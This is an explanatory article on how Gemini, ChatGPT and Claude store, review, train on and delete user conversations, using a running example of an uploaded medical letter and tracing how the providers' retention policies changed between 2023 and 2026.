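# Whether AI services keep copies of what users tell them, and what that means for privacy

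## What happens to a message after it is sent to an AI service

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them through a website or phone app, but the programs run on servers controlled by the provider, the company that offers the service. Every question and attached document therefore leaves the user's device. The provider needs the text for a few seconds to compute a reply. Whether it keeps the text after that, and for how long, depends on how it has built the service. Keeping a stored copy after the reply is sent is usually called retention, and all the large providers do it in some form.

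Suppose a woman receives a letter from a heart clinic with her name, her date of birth, a diagnosis she doesn't understand and the name of a new drug. She uploads a photo of it to a chatbot through her personal account and asks what it means. Copies of the letter can then exist in about nine places. She can see three of them, and the delete button does not remove every copy.

Most of what outsiders know about these copies comes from the providers' own policies and help pages. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) compared five chatbots using these documents and the settings screens that users see, and did not claim to have audited the companies' internal systems. Remote attestation, a cryptographic proof that a server is running a particular piece of published software, could in principle give outsiders firmer evidence.

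### The model and the service around it

The part of a chatbot that writes the reply is the model, a very large file of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training, in which software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers little by little until the model predicts text well. After that the weights stay fixed. When the woman asks her question, the server runs the letter through the model to produce an answer, but this doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps no record of the letter. If she asks a follow-up question, the service has to run the letter and the earlier exchange through the model again, which it can do only because the service saved them.

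Her letter could affect a model only if the provider later picked her chat for training use, which means taking stored conversations to build or improve models. The effect would then show up in a later version, not in the one that answered her. A model may also memorise some of its training text, becoming able to reproduce passages of it.

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes leaks of stored chats from leaks through the model. It classes the model as "not directly involved" when a stored chat gets out through a break-in or a court case, but treats the model as the data store when it repeats its training text to a stranger. A chat that was never used for training can therefore still leak from the database where it is stored.

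### From upload to reply

An AI service can record much more than the question a user sends. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, software reads the text in an uploaded picture, and Google then handles that text like a typed question. Google also collects the user's IP address, device identifiers and approximate location, which it broadens before storage to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Christakis counts all of this as interaction data, along with voice recordings, facts the service has noted about the user and records produced by safety checks.

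To produce a reply, the server holds the message in working memory along with many intermediate results computed from it. Those results take a lot of computing to reproduce, so a provider may keep them in case the user sends a follow-up question. OpenAI's developer documentation describes such a cache, which is encrypted, stored on the machine that did the computing, and automatically deleted within 24 hours (as of November 2026). Users cannot see this copy and have no setting to control it.

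### The copies a user can see

ChatGPT saves chats in a user's account history so that the user can return to them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays there until the user deletes it, and archiving it doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it. A deleted chat disappears from the user's screen immediately, and OpenAI schedules the copy on its own systems for erasure within 30 days (as of November 2026). The exceptions are chats that OpenAI must keep longer for security or legal reasons, and chats that it has already de-identified (stripped of names and other identifying details) and separated from the account.

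Her letter may also be stored separately from the chat. ChatGPT automatically saves many uploads to an area called Library, or Space on some paid plans, so that people can reuse them without uploading them again. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat does not delete the file. The contents of a deleted file may also remain in the chat, so she would have to delete both to remove the letter.

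Some services also have a memory feature, which stores facts about a user, or draws on past chats, to shape later replies. After reading the letter, the service might note that she takes a blood thinner and use that fact weeks later when she asks for a recipe. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI stores saved memories apart from chats, so the note about the drug can outlive the conversation it came from. To get rid of the fact, she must delete both the memory and the chat, and remove it from any saved file or connected app, such as an email account, where it appears. She can look at a summary of what the service remembers, but OpenAI says the summary leaves things out. The control labelled "Don't mention this again" only makes future references rarer. Switching memory off does not delete past chats, and if she switches it on again, the service may form new memories from them. Google's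 Gemini is simpler on this point, because deleting a chat stops the service from using it to personalise replies.

She could have avoided most of this with a temporary chat, which the provider leaves out of the visible history. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat creates no memories and no Library file, and OpenAI does not train on it, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. As of October 2026, Google kept temporary chats for 72 hours, partly to have them available if a system failed. McNeal (2026) reported in November, in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, that Google had then announced it would keep chats held with history off for about two months.

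### The copies a user cannot see

Providers run automated checks on conversations for things like fraud or plans for violence, and these checks create their own records. OpenAI says the abuse logs for its programming interface may include the question, the reply and the output of the classifier, the program that checks the conversation. If a classifier flags a chat as a possible breach of the rules, the provider may keep it for longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and its classifier score for up to seven (as of late 2026). A letter from a heart clinic is unlikely to be flagged. But Mireshghallah and Li object that the criteria are opaque, and they write that Anthropic's delete button does not remove flagged material.

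Backups affect every user. A company copies its databases at intervals so that it can restore them after a failure, and a chat deleted from the live database stays in the older copies until they expire. OpenAI allows up to 30 more days for backups of deleted files in business workspaces. Mireshghallah and Li reported in 2025 that Google kept encrypted backups for up to six months.

In human review, employees or contractors read some conversations to rate the answers or check for abuse. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, who judge whether a reply was poor or harmful and suggest a better one. The woman cannot see a reviewer's copy of her chat, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. As of October 2026, Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years because, it says, they are disconnected from the user's account. This protects most messages, but it protects her letter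 less, because disconnecting the account does not by itself remove a name and date of birth from the text. Google tells users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". If she turns off chat saving, human review continues only for safety purposes and for any feedback she sends.

OpenAI lists four reasons authorised staff or contractors may open a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. It says it logs all such access, but the log is for the company's use, and users would not learn from it that someone had read their messages.

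### Training sets and the trained model

If she has left the relevant setting on, the provider may also copy her chat into a training set. Anthropic does this with de-identified chats and may keep the de-identified copies for up to five years (as of late 2026). If she deletes the chat or turns the setting off, Anthropic leaves the chat out of future training but does not remove it from training runs already under way or from finished models.

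Mireshghallah and Li found that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to train on a whole conversation when the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply, even if the user had opted out of training. If the woman clicks thumbs up under the explanation of her diagnosis, she may be allowing the provider to train on her letter too.

The last place a message may end up is the finished model, though "copy" may be too strong a word there. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly rather than storing documents, and one message among billions of texts normally leaves no passage that anyone could extract. Models do sometimes memorise passages, however, and experiments have measured how often this happens and for what kinds of text. Users cannot see when a model has memorised their text, and they cannot delete it. To keep the passage from appearing, the provider would have to retrain the model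 without the message or block the passage from the model's output.

### Why providers keep the copies

Users want some of these copies kept. A chatbot with no history would be irritating to use, and a patient who returns after her next appointment may be glad that the first letter is still there.

Providers also have their own reasons for keeping messages. Google must state a legal ground for each use of data from people in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and its list is a useful guide to motives. Answering the question falls under its contract with the user. Improving models and detecting abuse fall under "legitimate interests", which do not depend on the user's agreement. Memory and the use of voice recordings rest on consent, which the user can withdraw. Responding to demands from authorities falls under legal obligation.

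Legal duties can override a user's choice to delete a chat. A court may issue a preservation order, which requires a company to keep possible evidence that it would otherwise delete. In 2025, OpenAI came under such an order in its dispute with the New York Times and had to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told its customers at the time that the order did not affect training. A user's deleted chats could therefore have remained in storage while their opt-out from training still applied.

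Advertising is the newest reason for keeping conversations. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Christakis found that personalisation was on by default and that, where memory was also on, the system used past chats and stored memories to choose advertisements. OpenAI promises that it does not share conversations with advertisers, which is compatible with personalisation because it can match advertisements to users itself. Stored chats still help the provider earn money, which gives it a motive to keep them that is unrelated to answering users' questions. As of October 2026, Google did not use Gemini chats to select advertisements and promised to tell users if that changed.

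### "We do not train on it" and "we do not have it"

Everything so far concerns consumer services, which are chatbots that people use through personal accounts, free or paid, under the provider's consumer terms. Business services are provided under commercial contracts with their own data terms. They include workplace versions of the chatbots and the programming interface, or API, through which other companies build a provider's model into their own products.

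The clinic that wrote the letter might use a business service to draft its correspondence. OpenAI does not train on text from its business services unless the customer opts in, and this has been the rule for the API since March 2023. But a promise not to train on text does not stop a provider from keeping a copy. By default, OpenAI logs API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse (as of November 2026), and some functions store material until the customer deletes it. Anthropic likewise keeps chats in its workplace products so that the customer's staff can return to them.

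The contract term that comes closest to ensuring that a provider has no copy is zero data retention, under which it does not store a business customer's prompts and replies. OpenAI grants this only to customers it has approved, and with exceptions. Some functions still store data, and if a scan suggests that an uploaded image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. OpenAI may also exclude particular models from a customer's zero data retention, after written notice, when it needs to investigate a severe risk.

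Business terms protect the customer, who is often not the person typing. With a work account, the employer's administrators control settings that a private user would control herself. According to Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026), they decide whether staff may delete their Gemini chats. If someone types a message into a health app built on OpenAI's API, the app's maker can keep a copy under its own rules, regardless of what OpenAI does with the copy that passes through its servers.

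She could avoid the provider by running a freely downloadable model on her own computer, and would then hold the only copies of her messages. Christakis notes that such models are usually smaller and less capable, and that most people lack the hardware and skill to run them.

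## What the companies' own documents say they keep

Anyone who uses a chatbot on a provider's servers has to rely on the provider's written rules to know what it keeps, and those rules are spread across several documents. Google's rules for Gemini are in its general privacy policy, a separate notice for the chatbot, a long page of questions and answers, and help pages for individual settings. A user who reads only the notice will miss some of the exceptions.

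These documents are worth something because they are public promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. In the European Union, data protection law requires a company to tell people how long it will keep their data or, if it can't give a period, how it will decide. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it keeps data longer than it says. It takes much less risk by leaving the exceptions vague, and companies rely heavily on phrases such as "legitimate business or legal purposes."

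People outside a company can't tell from its promises what its servers do. Google, for example, says that when a user deletes something, it first aims to remove the material from view and then starts a process to delete it from its storage systems. The user can see the material disappear from view but has to trust Google to delete it from storage.

The documents also go out of date quickly. On 12 November 2026, Google's page still listed a 72-hour storage period for Gemini's temporary chats. Within a week, the company announced a period about twenty times as long.

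### Three services side by side

The table compares personal accounts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. The Gemini column reflects Google's notice as updated on 13 October 2026, its questions and answers as updated on 26 October, and the November change. A dash marks a gap in the table and does not mean that the company keeps nothing. Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek have their own privacy policies, so readers should not assume these periods apply to them.

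| | Gemini (October 2026, plus the November change) | ChatGPT (November 2026) | Claude (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default training use | On for adults before the November change; accounts of the new default conflict | On unless the user opts out | Depends on the user's training setting |
| Ordinary chats | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes them | Up to five years for de-identified training copies |
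| After deletion | Gone from view at once; copies that reviewers have read remain | Erasure within 30 days, except for de-identified chats and those OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons | No use in future training; no removal from training under way or from finished models |
| Temporary chats | 72 hours, rising to about two months | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default |
| Flagged conversations | Longer if needed for security or to prevent fraud and abuse; period not stated | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons | Up to two years; safety scores up to seven |
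| Chats read by reviewers | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat | Staff may open chats for four reasons, one of which an opt-out removes | — |
| Uploaded files | Same rules as the chat | Many go to a separate Library and outlive the chat | — |
| Chats with feedback | Up to three years | In 2025, a rating allowed training on the whole chat despite an opt-out | — |

The periods in the "ordinary chats" row matter most to people who don't delete their chats. ChatGPT's period has no end date, while Gemini deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user switches this off and keeps them indefinitely. Someone who deletes chats regularly will never reach the 18 months, so the rows on deletion, review and feedback matter more to them.

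### What Gemini does by default

Until November 2026, Gemini users could not keep their chat history without also letting Google train its models on it, because one setting, Keep activity, controlled both. With it on, Google saved the user's chats and uploads, could train on them and could send some of them to human reviewers. With it off, the user lost the saved history, and some connected services stopped working, including Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google's document tools. The feature that lets Gemini carry out longer tasks in a browser on Google's servers also stopped working.

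The setting was on by default for adults. Notebookcheck's *Google Gemini keeps reviewed chats for three years* pointed out in September 2026 that this also affected people who hadn't gone looking for a chatbot. On 4 September, Google began replacing its older voice assistant on Android phones with Gemini. People who had used the assistant to set timers and call relatives now had an app that saved their requests, and they couldn't switch back. Notebookcheck adds that Google may copy up to 90 days of a person's earlier calling and messaging requests into the Gemini record in "some regions", which Google does not name. The German version of the page uses "will" instead of "may".

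The November change splits Keep activity into two settings, one for history and one for training. According to McNeal, the History page in Settings has one box for "Chat content including text & uploads" and another for audio, live video and shared screens. Ticking a box lets Google use that material to improve its services. A letter uploaded as a photo is therefore covered by the first box, along with the typed question.

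Reports disagree about whether these boxes are on or off by default. According to McNeal, both history and training are off. Two days later, a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, said that both are off by default for people who had already turned Keep activity off. For everyone else, history stays on and they can decide separately about training. The second account is more plausible because it explains how some users could see both settings off while most still had a history. But it doesn't settle whether training is on or off by default for people who had left Keep activity on, who are probably the majority. It also doesn't cover new accounts.

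The default matters because most people never change it. Google was due to bring the new settings to all countries in the weeks after 17 November, so in early December some users may still have had the old single switch. Users can only be sure which version they have by checking the settings page.

Google writes that Gemini's settings do not control the processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". If the anonymising works, the resulting data no longer concerns any particular person, but users who have turned everything off might still be surprised that their chats are processed this way.

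When people use Gemini without signing in, Google applies its general privacy policy instead of the Gemini notice and doesn't link the chat to a Google account. The periods in the table may not apply to them.

### Turning off history does not stop storage

Switching off history stops new chats from appearing in the user's history, but the provider still keeps them for a time, contrary to what a user would reasonably expect. Under the October rules, Google held chats made with history off for 72 hours, the same as temporary chats, but Gemini used only the last 24 hours of conversation as context for its replies.

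By Google's account, answering the user required one day of storage. The other two days were for other purposes, such as protecting Google and its users. The new rule sets the period at about two months, so nearly all of it is now for purposes other than replying.

Google said that keeping temporary chats for two months instead of three days would improve safety as AI systems become more capable, Сизов reports. It could help, because someone planning a fraud or an attack over several weeks might leave no visible pattern in any three-day window, and a company can't check chats it has already deleted. But people choose a temporary chat when they have something sensitive to ask, and that question is now open to a break-in or a legal demand for two months. Сизов adds that Google did not answer when asked what had prompted the change, or whether it would affect how staff access and review the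 chats. Without those answers, it's hard to judge whether Google needs to keep the chats for two months or just finds it convenient.

Since the November change, Google has had the longest retention period for temporary chats of the three companies. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps Claude's equivalent, incognito chats, for 30 days by default. All three can hold some material longer to meet legal duties or investigate abuse. Google still does not train on temporary chats.

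### One rating can send a day's chats to reviewers

Google's feedback rule is easy to trigger by accident. Suppose the woman from the previous section has turned off Keep activity. In the morning she uploads the letter from her heart clinic and asks Gemini what it means. In the evening she asks for a pasta recipe, gets a bad one and sends feedback about it.

Under its October 2026 rules, Google then collects the feedback and any context that might help explain it. That context includes her last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files and material from connected apps, so Google collects the letter too. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google can use it to improve its products, including its machine-learning technology. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from her account.

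Because she complained about the recipe, Google can now use the letter in product development despite her choice to keep it out, and can keep a copy for years instead of days. Google says that people have to review reported problems in order to deal with them, and that the law sometimes requires it. That explains why staff need to see the bad recipe, but it is less clear why they need the rest of that day's conversation.

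OpenAI's rule was narrower in one respect. Mireshghallah and Li found in 2025 that a thumbs up or down let the company use only the conversation the user had rated. In both cases, the user comments on the quality of a reply, but the provider treats the click as permission to use much more text. People who have opted out of training should probably not rate replies, at least on a day when they have discussed something private.

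### Why deletion does not reach a reviewed chat

Google disconnects reviewed chats from users' accounts and presents this as a safeguard, but Notebookcheck points out that the separation is also why the reviewer's copy remains after a user deletes the chat. The delete button only removes material stored with the account. Google keeps related data with the reviewer's copy, such as the user's language, device type and general location.

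The woman's letter still carries her name, and she has less control over it than she had when it was linked to her account. She also can't tell whether a reviewer has it. Google describes the reviewed chats as "a subset", which could mean one in ten or one in a million. Deleting a chat soon after uploading it lowers the risk that a reviewer will get it first, but Google's wording gives no way to tell by how much.

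Notebookcheck advises users who want to clear out an old account to turn the setting off before deleting their record. If they delete first, anything they type before turning the setting off goes into the record they just emptied.

If someone shares a picture from a photo library with Gemini while Keep activity is on, Google can use the picture to improve its services with the help of reviewers. When Gemini operates Android apps for a user, it takes screenshots, which reviewers may also see. A screenshot can include anything visible in the app, such as other people's messages or an address that the user never typed into Gemini.

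By default, Google does not use audio recordings, live video or shared screens to improve its services, but it does use transcripts of spoken chats when the Keep activity setting is on. If the user later lets Google use audio, the permission also covers recordings that Google has already stored. According to Google's help page, deleting either the recording or the transcript of a live chat removes both.

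Gemini can also start listening by mistake, for example when a noise resembles "Hey Google", and a recording may begin a few seconds before the activation. If Gemini responds, Google treats the input like any other, so it stores some speech that nobody meant to send. It also uses transcripts of such recordings to reduce false starts.

### Records that outlast the conversation

Safety checks can leave records that outlast the chat. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the safety classifier's score for up to seven, so it could hold the score for five years after deleting the chat. The score reveals less about the user than the text does, but classifiers make mistakes, and once the text is deleted nobody can reread it to check whether the score was fair.

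Google keeps some records about a user, such as how often the person uses Gemini, for as long as the account exists. The record of how often someone uses Gemini doesn't reveal what any chat contained, and deleting chats doesn't remove it.

ChatGPT's saved memories can outlast the chat they came from, and so can some of what Gemini remembers. Google says Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats, but only until the user deletes the chat. A standing instruction to Gemini, such as "I take a blood thinner, so check recipes for me", stays until the user deletes the instruction itself. Users who have the memory summary can also view, edit and delete what it contains.

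If the clinic had emailed the letter and the woman had connected her Gmail account to Gemini, Gemini's replies might still reflect the email for days after she deleted it. Disconnecting Gmail would not remove anything Gemini had already saved in its own record.

When Gemini passes information to another service to complete a task, that service keeps it under its own rules, and deleting the Gemini chat does not delete that copy. Google warns that deleting a shared chat also does not remove its public link, which the user must delete separately. Small apps that other users have built with Gemini's Canvas feature are riskier, because their creators can see whatever a person types into them and save it wherever they like.

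Newer features that act for the user can keep data in additional places. When someone gives Gemini a longer task, it may use a browser and a computer on Google's servers. The remote browser handles cookies that keep the user signed in to websites, and the remote computer saves files that may contain sensitive details from the person's email or calendar. Users can delete this data in the Task settings, but this is separate from deleting their chats, and doing one leaves the other in place.

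Gemini in Chrome collects the content and address of the page the user has open and of any other tabs the user has shared with it. Google temporarily logs the page content to the user's account, but that log does not appear in the activity record, so a user who checks the record could wrongly conclude that Google had not logged the page.

### One letter, deleted the next day

To compare the rules, suppose the woman uploads her letter to Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude on 1 December 2026 and tries to delete it on 2 December. She uses either an ordinary chat with training allowed or the setting that keeps chats out of the visible history. No court has ordered the company to preserve data, and no automated check has flagged the letter.

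| Service and setting | Latest date a copy could exist | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, history and training on | December 2029 | A reviewer received the chat before she deleted it |
| Gemini, history off | About 1 February 2027 | The new two-month period; under the old rule, 4 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat, training allowed | No fixed date | OpenAI de-identified the chat before she deleted it, or the file is still in her Library |
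| ChatGPT, temporary chat | 31 December 2026 | The 30-day limit |
| Claude, ordinary chat, training allowed | December 2031 | Anthropic copied the chat into a training set before she deleted it |
| Claude, incognito chat | 31 December 2026 | The 30-day default |

The dates for ordinary chats are worst cases. In ChatGPT, the chat should be gone by 1 January 2027 if OpenAI has not de-identified it, and she can remove the Library copy whenever she remembers it. In Gemini, an unreviewed chat should disappear much sooner than 2029, though encrypted backups could still hold it until about June 2027 if the six-month limit that Mireshghallah and Li reported in 2025 still applies. In Claude, a chat she deletes after one day may never reach a training set.

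In the rows for temporary chats and for Gemini with history off, her attempt to delete the letter does nothing. Gemini does not list such a chat in her activity, so she can only wait for the period to run out. Under Google's new rule, an ordinary Gemini chat that no reviewer reads could leave Google's live systems before a chat she had deliberately kept out of her history. The ordinary chat would still be a risk, because if a reviewer did read it, Google would keep a copy with her name on it for three years.

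If she turns history off in Gemini and then sends feedback within a day of uploading the letter, the latest date in the second row moves from February 2027 to about December 2029. A flag would also change the last row, because Anthropic could then keep the letter until December 2028 and its safety score until December 2033.

In most of these cases, the setting she chose before uploading the letter matters more than how quickly she deletes it. The exception is the Library copy in ChatGPT, which stays until she remembers to delete it. In all six cases, it helps to cover her name and date of birth before she takes the photo. The provider would still have the diagnosis, but a reviewer who opened the copy three years later would not know who the patient was.

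## How the rules on keeping data have changed

The dates worked out for the heart-clinic letter are correct only under the rules of early December 2026. A provider can change a retention period by editing a web page, and the earlier wording then disappears from its site. Finding out what a company promised last year requires a copy that somebody saved at the time.

Several organisations save copies of companies' privacy policies. The Internet Archive stores web pages of every kind, while smaller projects follow only companies' terms and privacy policies. ConductAtlas (2026), one of these smaller trackers, compared the 19 March 2026 version of Google's Gemini privacy page with the version from two days later and found that four of 374 sentences differed. Google had updated the date and started using the name Memory for the feature that draws on past chats, a change that ConductAtlas rated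 as minor. The tracker records the minute it saved each copy, along with a fingerprint, a long string of characters that software computes from the file. If anyone later altered one letter of the copy, the fingerprint would no longer match it.

Google put at least nine different dates on that page between 10 March and 16 November 2026, so it revised the page about once a month. Most of the revisions did not change the storage periods. Between the August and October versions, Google changed the name of its feature for longer jobs from Gemini Spark to Tasks and added a second source from which it may import a person's calling and texting history. It kept the 72 hours for temporary chats, the 18-month default and the three years for reviewed chats. The important change came between 12 and 16 November, when Google removed the 72-hour period for temporary chats from the page.

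Archived copies of Google's policies show what it promised, but not whether it deleted chats on time. They also don't record changes a company makes without editing its policy. When Google switched Android phones from its voice assistant to Gemini, as Notebookcheck reported, users came under the Gemini rules without any change to the wording.

### Anthropic's training choice of August 2025

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Its standard retention period was 30 days, which it had introduced in an earlier notice, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, with the single sentence "We've changed our default data retention period to 30 days." That sentence doesn't give the previous period, so readers can't tell from it whether the change was good or bad for users.

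On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company would keep users' chats for five years instead of 30 days if they allowed training. If they refused, the limit would stay at 30 days. The choice also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when someone used it through a personal account. It did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to the API.

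New users made the choice while signing up, and existing users saw a pop-up window. According to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a guide from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), the window had an "Accept" button and a switch labelled "Help improve Claude", which users had to turn off before accepting to refuse training. Someone who clicked "Accept" just to close the window therefore agreed to training and to five years of storage. The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reported that both would begin immediately.

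Anthropic described all this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025) compared the old and new policies for Open Terms Archive, a project that keeps successive versions of companies' terms. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler concluded that the company had moved from asking permission to assuming it. Both descriptions are accurate, since users did get a choice, but the result for an inattentive user went from no training to training. In Anthropic's favour, it did not let silence count as agreement indefinitely, because anyone who ignored the window had to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. That requirement protects people less when one answer is already selected.

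Wheeler also noticed that Anthropic had added device location to the data it collects automatically. Even if users opted out, the company could still process chats that its safety checks had flagged or that users had reported through feedback. The five-year period also applied to feedback.

The deadline shows why saved copies of web pages are useful. On the day of the announcement, *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reported that users had until 28 September to choose. *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (Goldfarb, 2025), a law firm's client note, still gave that date on 17 September. Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October, under the original dateline of 28 August. The company must have edited the page after publishing it, probably in late September. The change gave users ten more days, but someone reading only today's page would think that Anthropic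 had offered six weeks from the start.

Anthropic said users' chats would help it detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. When Loizos asked what had prompted the change, the company pointed to its blog post.

The longer period covers only people who agree to training, which is a better clue to its purpose. Someone using Claude to run a scam can refuse, so five years of storage would do little to catch individual offenders. It makes sense as a way to collect training material, some of it for the classifiers that look for abuse. Improving safety is a plausible reason in that narrower sense, but it depends on training just as much as improving coding does.

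In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote loosely of extending "data retention" and of tools that "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". By late 2026 it was more specific, describing the five-year period as a limit on de-identified training copies. The company may have changed what it stores, or it may only have described the same practice more carefully.

### Google's 72 hours, and what replaced them

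Google's 72-hour rule lasted at least two and a half years. In May 2024 it already applied to chats held with history off, and Google said it needed the time to provide the service and process feedback. When Google introduced temporary chats in August 2025, Engadget's *Gemini will remember more (or less) of what you say* reported that the 72 hours were there so that users could return to a chat or comment on it. By August 2026 Google had added protecting itself, its users and the public as a reason. These explanations are a weak guide to how Google chose 72 hours, because they changed twice while the period stayed the same. Google may still have had several reasons throughout and mentioned different ones in different places.

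Other practices are equally old. TechRadar's *From chatterbox to archive*, published when Google gave the chatbot its present name, already reported that people read and labelled conversations and that Google kept them for years.

Google changed several settings in the summer of 2025. Android Central's *Gemini blazes past the old Assistant with this useful setting change* reported that Google had emailed users to say that, from 7 July, Gemini would be able to work with some of the apps on their phones even when their activity setting was off. This helped privacy in one way, since people no longer had to let Google store their chats to get help with their apps. But the email alarmed some users, who had probably assumed that turning the setting off kept Gemini out of those apps altogether. Google replied that users still decided which apps Gemini could access.

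In August Google renamed the Gemini Apps Activity setting Keep Activity. The setting stayed off for people who had already turned it off, as AndroidGuys noted. For everyone else, it would cover a sample of future uploads, such as files and photos, according to Search Engine Journal (2025). In the same announcement Google introduced a memory of past chats, which was on by default, and temporary chats, its most private mode, which users had to choose each time.

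The revision of November 2026 extended the storage period from 72 hours to about two months, which lengthened the time during which a reviewer could open a chat. Google's stated purposes hardly changed, and it still said that it used these chats to respond, process feedback and protect people, with help from human reviewers. Сизов reports that the updated page still mentions system failures as a reason for storage, but they can't explain the change, because three days of storage had been enough for the same risk in October.

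Google's blog post about "updated controls" began by saying that users could now keep their history without letting Google train on it. Later, it presented longer storage as a step to make Gemini safer "as AI systems get smarter". *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes that passage, which gives the new period but not the old one. Only the word "Now" suggests that the period used to be shorter. Dellinger found the earlier figure in an archived copy of Google's page. On 17 November, the settings screen in the app still gave the period as 72 hours, contradicting the blog post, presumably because the change had not yet reached users.

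Google declined to comment to Dellinger beyond pointing to the blog post. It has not published how much abuse it missed under the old limit or how it arrived at two months. The safety argument may be right, and unlike Anthropic's rule, this one fits its stated purpose, because it applies to people who have refused training. But nobody outside the company can judge whether three weeks would have worked as well.

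### OpenAI's constant periods and growing uses

OpenAI's storage periods have changed much less. In April 2023 it let ChatGPT users turn off their chat history. OpenAI did not use chats held with history off for training, but kept them for 30 days to check for abuse. A single setting controlled both history and training until OpenAI separated them in 2024. Google also used one setting for both until November 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI still kept temporary chats for up to 30 days, although a court order in 2025 had made it keep some chats past their normal deletion date.

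The retention periods in OpenAI's policies barely changed between 2023 and 2026, but the company began using stored chats for more purposes. In 2024 it let ChatGPT remember particular facts, and in April 2025 it extended this memory so that replies could draw on all of a user's past chats. From February 2026, if memory was on, past chats could also help to select advertisements. A question about debt typed in 2023 could then influence which advertisement appeared beside a recipe. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations have no expiry date, so OpenAI can find new uses for them without extending how long it keeps them.

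### Do the periods only get longer?

The table lists the main changes and how each affected storage and what users could control. The changes have not been a steady move towards longer storage.

| Date | Provider | Storage | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI | 30 days for chats with history off, where chats had previously had no limit | Users can turn off history and training together |
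| 2024 | OpenAI | No change | Users can keep history and refuse training |
| July 2025 | Google | No change | Gemini can use phone apps without the activity setting |
| August 2025 | Google | 72 hours for the new temporary chats | Temporary chats arrive; memory of past chats is on by default |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | 30 days to five years for users who allow training | Training is on unless the user turns it off |
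| November 2026 | Google | 72 hours to about two months for temporary chats and chats with history off | Users can keep history and refuse training |

OpenAI's 2023 change let people have their chats stored for a shorter time, and Google's temporary chats did the same in 2025. Separating chat history from training is also a gain, because people no longer lose their history if they refuse to let their chats be used for training. Google seems to be applying the idea more widely. TechRadar's *Google is finally letting you keep your Search History* reported a similar separation for its search engine.

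In these cases, when a provider changed how long it kept data, the new period was longer, and the improvements were extra settings. Anthropic's move to 30 days might be an exception, but the notice doesn't give the old period, so it is impossible to tell from the notice. Extra settings help people who look for them, while a longer period applies to everyone it covers, including people who chose their settings years ago and have not thought about them since.

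Google's November change therefore helped people who wanted a searchable history but didn't want their chats used for training, while those who had already given up history for privacy became worse off through no action of their own. The woman with the heart-clinic letter might now do better to keep history on, opt out of training and delete the chat the same evening, provided that opting out also keeps the chat from the reviewers who rate Gemini's answers, as turning off the old setting did.

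### What makes companies change the rules

Training is the clearest cause of these changes. Anthropic gave it as a reason, and its five-year retention period applies when the user agrees to training and not otherwise. Google attributes its longer period to abuse detection, and the evidence for this is the company's own statement and a rule consistent with it. A court order can suspend a deletion promise without any change to the company's policy. When a company moves into advertising, its policy changes because its business has changed, and old chats become more valuable to it.

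Competition and complaints seem to push the other way. Before Google split its setting, a paying subscriber posted a *Feature Request* on its developer forum asking for the split, and argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Grok maker xAI already offered it. One post doesn't show that Google acted because of complaints, but it does show that Google was late and that at least some customers had noticed. Competition may do less to limit storage periods, because when Google gave users the split its rivals already had, it also set a limit for temporary chats twice as long as theirs.

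Almost all the evidence about the companies' motives comes from their own announcements, and reporters who asked for more got little. Internal discussions may have matched the public explanations, but there is no way to tell from saved web pages.

### Whether new terms reach old chats

Both large changes applied mainly to what users typed afterward. Google wrote that it would keep "future chats" for around two months, and Anthropic limited its new terms to new or resumed chats. Limiting the changes this way partly protects the companies, because one that quietly applied looser terms to things people had already typed would risk a charge of deception in the United States.

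New features can apply to data a company already holds. OpenAI's memory can use conversations from before the feature existed, and so can the advertising that relies on memory. Google's permission for audio also covers recordings it has already stored. In these cases the company keeps the old data under the same retention rule but can use it for a new purpose.

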